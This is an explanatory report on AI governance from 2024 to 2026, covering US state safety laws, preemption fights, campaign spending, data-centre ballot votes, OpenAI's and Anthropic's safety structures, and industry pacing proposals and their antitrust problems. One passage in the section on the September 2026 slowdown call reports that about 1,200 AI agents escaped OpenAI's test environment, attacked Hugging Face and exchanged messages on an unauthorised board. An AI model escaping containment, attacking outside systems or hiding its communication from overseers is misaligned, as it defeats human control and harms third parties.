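If Taylor is right, support for speed should weaken as AI causes more conflict at home. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. People may not vote on the opinions they give pollsters, but candidates soon found that this issue did influence votes.

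The AI industry had hoped to copy cryptocurrency companies, which spent heavily and successfully on the 2024 elections. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that few Americans own cryptocurrency, so few cared how politicians treated it. AI affects nearly everyone. Parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, workers worry about their jobs, and people who live near data centres blame them for higher electricity bills. Few of these voters are worried about losing control of a superintelligent machine, but many would support the same laws as people who are.

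### A veto in California and a 99–1 vote in Washington

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

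Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by about three to one in 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, while Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His criticism was fair, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also focuses on the largest models.

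The industry's allies then tried preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no national safety rules in their place. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that in the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the measure's main sponsor, and abandoned it within a day. She objected mainly on behalf of children and musicians.

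On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count overstates opposition to the ban, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. By November Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again.

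### What the states now require

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. It does not require audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

New York's legislature passed the stronger RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The final version, from March 2026, closely follows California's law and drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. An earlier amendment had already removed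 outside audits. But the rewrite also added a useful oversight office, supported by fees from large developers. The office can demand further reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois brought back the audits in SB 315, originally a bill about predatory loans. On May 21, 2026, the state's senators replaced its text with AI safety rules, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Senate passed it 52 to 5, and the House followed 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but the trade group TechNet objected to the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The law applies to risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6,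 he said Congress had not acted because many of its members were "captive to special interests".

However, lawmakers had delayed most of the Illinois duties. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists January 2028 as the start date for audits, incident reports and published safety plans.

| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | Main duties begin | Deadline for reporting incidents | Yearly outside audits | Bars release of a dangerous model |
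|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Dropped | Dropped |
| SB 315, Illinois | May 2026, as an AI bill | Signed July 2026 | January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | No |

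Each of the three laws took between 12 and 22 months from its introduction until its main duties took effect. But developers will face their first compulsory audits almost four years after Wiener proposed them in SB 1047, and two years later than that bill would have required. The laws should matter beyond their own states, because a company gains little by keeping a second, weaker safety plan for everyone else. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the American AI market.

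Some other states backed down under pressure. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill much like SB 53. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

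### The White House and Congress

President Trump could not repeal state AI laws, so in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's later attempts to override these laws, none of which had become a statute by the end of November 2026.

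Technology executives had more success opposing a plan to test new models. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerously good at finding security flaws had alarmed officials. They drafted an order asking companies to let the government examine such models up to 90 days before release. Trump was about to sign it in May when Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, campaigned against it overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump cancelled the signing ceremony and said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

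The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It leaves testing voluntary and states that nothing in it authorises a licensing requirement. Industry sources told Gold (2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*) that many AI companies had wanted a shorter review. Even so, Trump, who had opposed nearly all AI regulation, accepted some government testing about two months after Anthropic's announcement.

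Party rivalry also hindered a stronger law. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill under which licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described it as the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. Some had a better reason to object, which was the length of the ban on state regulation. Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a conference covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

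### Europe postpones

The European Union's AI Act faced similar pressure after it became law. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Parliament and the national governments accepted a delay.

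The Commission justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This was true, but the delay means that the first of these rules will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. The duties on makers of general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the delay mostly affects everyday uses of AI, not the most powerful models.

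### What the campaign money bought

American law lets super PACs spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest, started in August 2025 with money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single national AI law with light regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), it planned to talk about whatever voters in a district cared about, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Meta separately set aside $65 million for state elections.

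Public First, which favours stricter rules, had raised $80 million by the summer. Half came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which critics regard as an attempt at regulatory capture. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the two groups' results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

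| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Largest contest between them | $8 million against Alex Bores, who lost | $15 million for Bores |

The win rates, 85 and 59 percent, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates who were going to win anyway. The contest over Alex Bores is more informative. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a crowded Democratic primary in Manhattan. His defeat was the industry's best-known success, but Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him, so the larger sum did not decide the result.

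The victory also drew protests from OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In one late exception, committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on the campaign of a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

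Winning candidates did not always side with their donors either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly supported state AI laws. Donors may still benefit, since a friendly senator can help block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election.

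### What voters decided in November 2026

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the election was a referendum on Trump and that the cost of living was the biggest complaint, so AI was probably not the main reason for the result.

Many voters said AI influenced their vote, but few ranked it above other issues. More than half told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which fewer than 1 percent called them the most important issue, and Gallup found that they ranked tenth out of eleven. These results are compatible because a voter can have several major reasons for a choice but only one most important issue. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger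 AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that NBC's figure was 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans. This gap suggests that some people who would have voted Democratic anyway added AI to their list of reasons.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by three survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 percent to 25. Opposition was still linked to preferring Democrats after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. This suggests that data centres may have changed votes, but a survey taken at one time cannot establish whether they did or whether people adopted their preferred candidate's view. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that they still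 voted mainly for Republicans.

The local ballot measures avoid this problem because people voted on data centres directly. Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). (Other counts are slightly higher.) The exception was Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people in North Dakota. Many of the measures in the Midwest capped a data centre's power demand at 25 megawatts, and one in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on the type that uses the most water. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent voted for restrictions. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

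These places were not a random sample, since most had a project or an active campaign against one, but national polls show a similar pattern. In the survey published by Talking Points Memo, 65 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Most opponents were therefore objecting to externalities they could observe directly.

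The votes will do little directly for AI safety, because a 25-megawatt limit doesn't require developers to test their models. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio's approved projects will largely go ahead. Companies can also build elsewhere. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. If enough communities refuse data centres, a shortage of computing power might slow AI development somewhat, but it would slow safety research too.

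The new Congress will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to regulate them. Even if every Democratic senator supports a bill, it needs four Republican votes to reach 60. To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. After the election, Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that hearings will come first and that measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and limits on chip exports, have the best chance of becoming law. Trahan has begun rewriting her bill so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte has not agreed to the change.

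### Rules without elections

China's government can impose rules on technology without the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate. On August 30, 2021, it announced that children could play online games only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for one hour a day. The rule took effect two days later. Australia allowed a year between passing its social media age limit and enforcing it.

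The same government could order every Chinese AI company to stop training new models, but it has strong reasons not to. Provincial officials have long earned promotion partly by producing growth, so they compete for data centres and AI companies as eagerly as American governors do. In August 2025 the national government set a target of more than 70 percent take-up of AI devices and agents by 2027. American limits on chip sales also give Chinese leaders the kind of foreign threat Taylor described. Abolishing elections would remove the two-year term, the super PAC and the influence of voters like those in Piqua, but it would leave most of the incentives to race in place.

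### Captured, or waiting for the public?

There is a good case that the industry has captured lawmakers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models, Colorado weakened its law before a court had ruled, and the White House cut its testing period by two-thirds after executives complained. No American law yet gives an official clear authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. SB 53 and SB 315 passed with support from at least one of the companies they regulate, which suggests that the companies supporting these laws did not expect to be hurt much by them.

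But these institutions did not act as fully captured ones would. Senators rejected preemption, which much of the industry badly wanted. Illinois restored the audits over TechNet's objections, and no one in the House voted against the bill. Two years after SB 1047 failed, legislators elected under much the same rules and dependent on the same kinds of donors were passing safety laws almost unanimously. By then the models had become visibly more dangerous and the public more worried.

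The American record therefore suggests that existing institutions can act once enough voters care. But they act most readily on harms that voters notice, and the loss of control over an AI system may have no visible effects until it is too late. Changes to campaign finance or Senate rules might shorten the delay, but the state laws passed without them. Institutions will face a harder test in 2027 if Congress votes on whether auditors can force a developer to change its plans. OpenAI has already said that government testers should not be able to block a release.

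## 2015 to 2026: AI companies that promised to put safety first

Some AI companies wrote limits on themselves into their charters, share structures and safety policies years before any legislature acted. This is a small-scale institutional reform that founders can make in weeks, and it changes who makes decisions and whose interests they must consider. If such rules could hold back commercial pressure, safe deployment would not have to wait for a new economic order.

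### OpenAI, from charity to company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that no shareholder could demand a return. Donors pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived, far too little to pay for the computing power that large models need. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control and capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would keep anything above that.

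OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI has never done this. It would also decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so the promise could hardly ever bind it.

On November 17, 2023, the non-profit's board used its main power and dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him agreed to leave.

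Altman's dismissal was not a clear-cut conflict between safety and profit. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or speed, although Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but that authority had little practical effect once the staff and the main investor could take the business elsewhere.

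Six months later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, left OpenAI. Leike complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints the company's reply, in which it said it would accept later release dates if its safety standards required them.

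Investors, meanwhile, wanted OpenAI to have a more conventional corporate structure. They could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if it did not reorganise by the end of 2025. OpenAI had announced a plan that included ending the non-profit's control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have gone to court to block it. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan.

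OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 abolished the cap on investors' profits, which no investor had come close to reaching. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, although almost the same people sat on both boards. On safety questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. State officials, who had the power to sue, preserved more of the original promise than the board did in 2023.

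### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who give up profit for safety but doesn't require them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

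In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of the directors and, eventually, a majority. Their choices have included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

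Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, was more specific. It borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon would need stronger safeguards than earlier models. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to weaken the model or postpone it.

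The policy had a small test in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes how safety staff warned Amodei just before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might have reached that level. Competitors were about to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for nearly a week of tests, which showed the model was less dangerous than staff had feared.

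Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Karnofsky (2024) defended this approach in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, before he joined the company. He argued that mature safety standards could take decades of research, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, much as they do with software. This is a good answer to the complaint that early policies were vague. However, the freedom to revise a promise also lets a company drop it when it becomes expensive. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally because it thought less careful competitors would take the lead.

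| Device | Who can use it | What they can stop | Known use against commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2015–2025 | A majority of directors | Almost anything, by replacing the chief executive | Dismissed Altman in 2023, reversed within five days |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Nobody; it applied automatically | Payments to investors above the cap | None; abolished before it mattered |
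| OpenAI's safety committee | A committee of the Foundation's board | The release of a model | None made public |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Directors, and larger shareholders in court | Nothing directly | None made public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, through the directors they choose | Anything the board can stop | None made public |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's own leaders | Training or release | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for nearly a week in 2025 |

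The longest delays seem to have come from executives' own judgement. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, and kept it for research. It also held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches, a programmer's newsletter that is very critical of the company, quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. These decisions are evidence of restraint, but they depended on who was in charge.

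On November 19, 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, giving it many new owners who may care mostly about profit. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told, but they can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff.

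### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

By the time of the listing, Anthropic had publicly asked its whole industry to slow down. The immediate cause was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then paused some training and its work on the next Astra model.

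According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international slowdown in AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves.

In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned. He warned that the companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Jon Benton, another Anthropic employee, had left shortly before and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety.

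Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and eventually governments would bring in China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

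Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei and linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises a longer statement in which Altman said pacing did not mean stopping. He added that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run would be safe, before runs it expected to make a model much more capable.

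President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. The companies could carry out the first of Amodei's steps by themselves, but the two governments that mattered most rejected the last one within days.

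### The essays of November 30

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published a second part. Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready by then. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, that more than 100 others were following, and that smaller research projects continued. Those projects will recover some of the lost time.

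Anthropic also began testing a rule that applies for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it can use the model for safety and security research, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei compared the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

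He wants Congress to require a longer wait of everyone at the frontier. His five principles for a law are:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies, and officials can block a model that is too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
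4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

In June, Amodei had already asked for outside testing and a power to block releases, so the waiting period was the main addition. Its effect depends on how often a company trains a new model. If it trains one every six months, 14 days is about 8 percent of the cycle and 90 days is about half. The company can keep using its previous model during the wait, so neither period would stop research altogether.

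Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's essay the same day. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The main condition for passing the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

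OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three words of a text. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower score. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies calculate the score differently, and it also depends on which text they use. Perplexity also measures skill at prediction rather than danger. OpenAI didn't propose a specific threshold or say who should enforce the limits, whereas Amodei at least said that a public agency should set the thresholds.

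### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company also did not say that anyone would check the 14-day rule, although safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. Better monitoring, for example, can make a model both safer and more useful for long tasks.

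Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its models from theft. This weakens the idea that Amodei announced a new sacrifice on November 30, but it is the best evidence that the delay was real, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

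Critics also point out that the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made the same complaint about several companies. The companies can reply that they promised to slow the development of future models, not to stop selling finished ones. OpenAI has long maintained that gradual releases are themselves a precaution, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that society adapts better to a series of progressively stronger models than to one sudden jump. Still, delaying a future model does not reduce this quarter's sales, and any commercial harm from the delay will become visible only if a competitor gets ahead in 2027.

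OpenAI's restraint is similarly hard to interpret. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this set it back against competitors. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and even a business that cared only about money would have stopped to fix that.

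Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions by confirming training dates and reading the logs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they would stay independent. Bank supervisors can work alongside bankers because the law requires banks to admit them, under threat of heavy fines. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic for a fifth of an employee's pay, he argues, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the promise has already been scaled back, because companies want to protect trade secrets and evaluators have not received full employee-like access.

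Amodei does not really disagree. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If he is right, the 14-day rule is best seen as a trial of something a law might later require, and legislators will learn very little from it unless an outsider records it.

### Who gains from the rules

In October 2025, before the slowdown, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the pacing proposal the latest attempt by established companies to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls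 for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Critics got better evidence in October, when a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked online. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. An Anthropic official promised to revise the part about state law, and in November Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law. These are significant concessions, but he made them after the leak, and his second essay named no bill that contains them.

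The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas this argument is taking place in public before voters who distrust the industry. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies. A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. In Gan's model of the race, a company will accept far more delay under a common rule than on its own, so it can support the rule for its own benefit and still be right about the danger.

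An audit that costs $50 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 5 percent of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion, so audits favour big companies unless small ones are exempt. The waiting period, by contrast, would most burden the company whose newest model is the best research assistant, which at present probably means Anthropic or OpenAI. A company trying to protect its lead would have little reason to invent that rule, though it might accept it to get the other rules.

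Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day the essay was published, to close at $106.45, WPXI reported. The rise doesn't establish that investors regard restraint as good business or expect regulation to keep competitors out, because it had other possible causes. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also known about the delay since October, so the price should already have reflected it. The essay contained other news too. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

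The rise suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. They might react differently to a year-long delay, or to one that let a competitor get ahead.

### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Two supermarket owners who want Sundays off may each decide to close, but competition law can forbid them from agreeing to do so. In 1989 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled against car dealers in Detroit who had agreed to shut their showrooms on Saturdays and most evenings. Customers had lost the benefit of dealers competing on opening hours.

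The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or, in general, cut output solely to reduce competition. For most other agreements, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI as a cut in output, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to succeed as a defense. Companies would face less legal risk if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable.

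In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A society of American engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and that any exceptions are up to Congress.

Judges have reason to be wary, since companies can also agree to be less safe. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after developing equipment to clean exhaust gases together, they secretly agreed not to do better than the law required. Outsiders can find it hard to tell an agreement like this from one to hold back a dangerous product.

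Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers buy. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They want three times their losses in damages, the usual penalty in such cases.

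*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that contains no leaked emails and treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and the plaintiffs use this to argue that he knew of the legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The companies have a reasonable defence, because the law allows competitors to watch one another and make similar decisions independently, and the reply "Dario is right" is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. But OpenAI's policy chief had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and a court may want to know what they discussed.

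### What a statute would change

Officials in both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, Trump's FTC chairman, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

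These officials are right about much of what the companies do. In 2014 the government announced that competitors could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a warning about a new way to trick AI models is very similar. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any antitrust exemption. Agreeing on when to train the next model, or how much computing power to use, is much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

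Clearer guidance would help with the easy cases. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and did not replace them, which ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls a costly error. But guidance describes only how federal officials intend to use their own powers. A subscriber or a state can still sue, and a new administration can change the policy.

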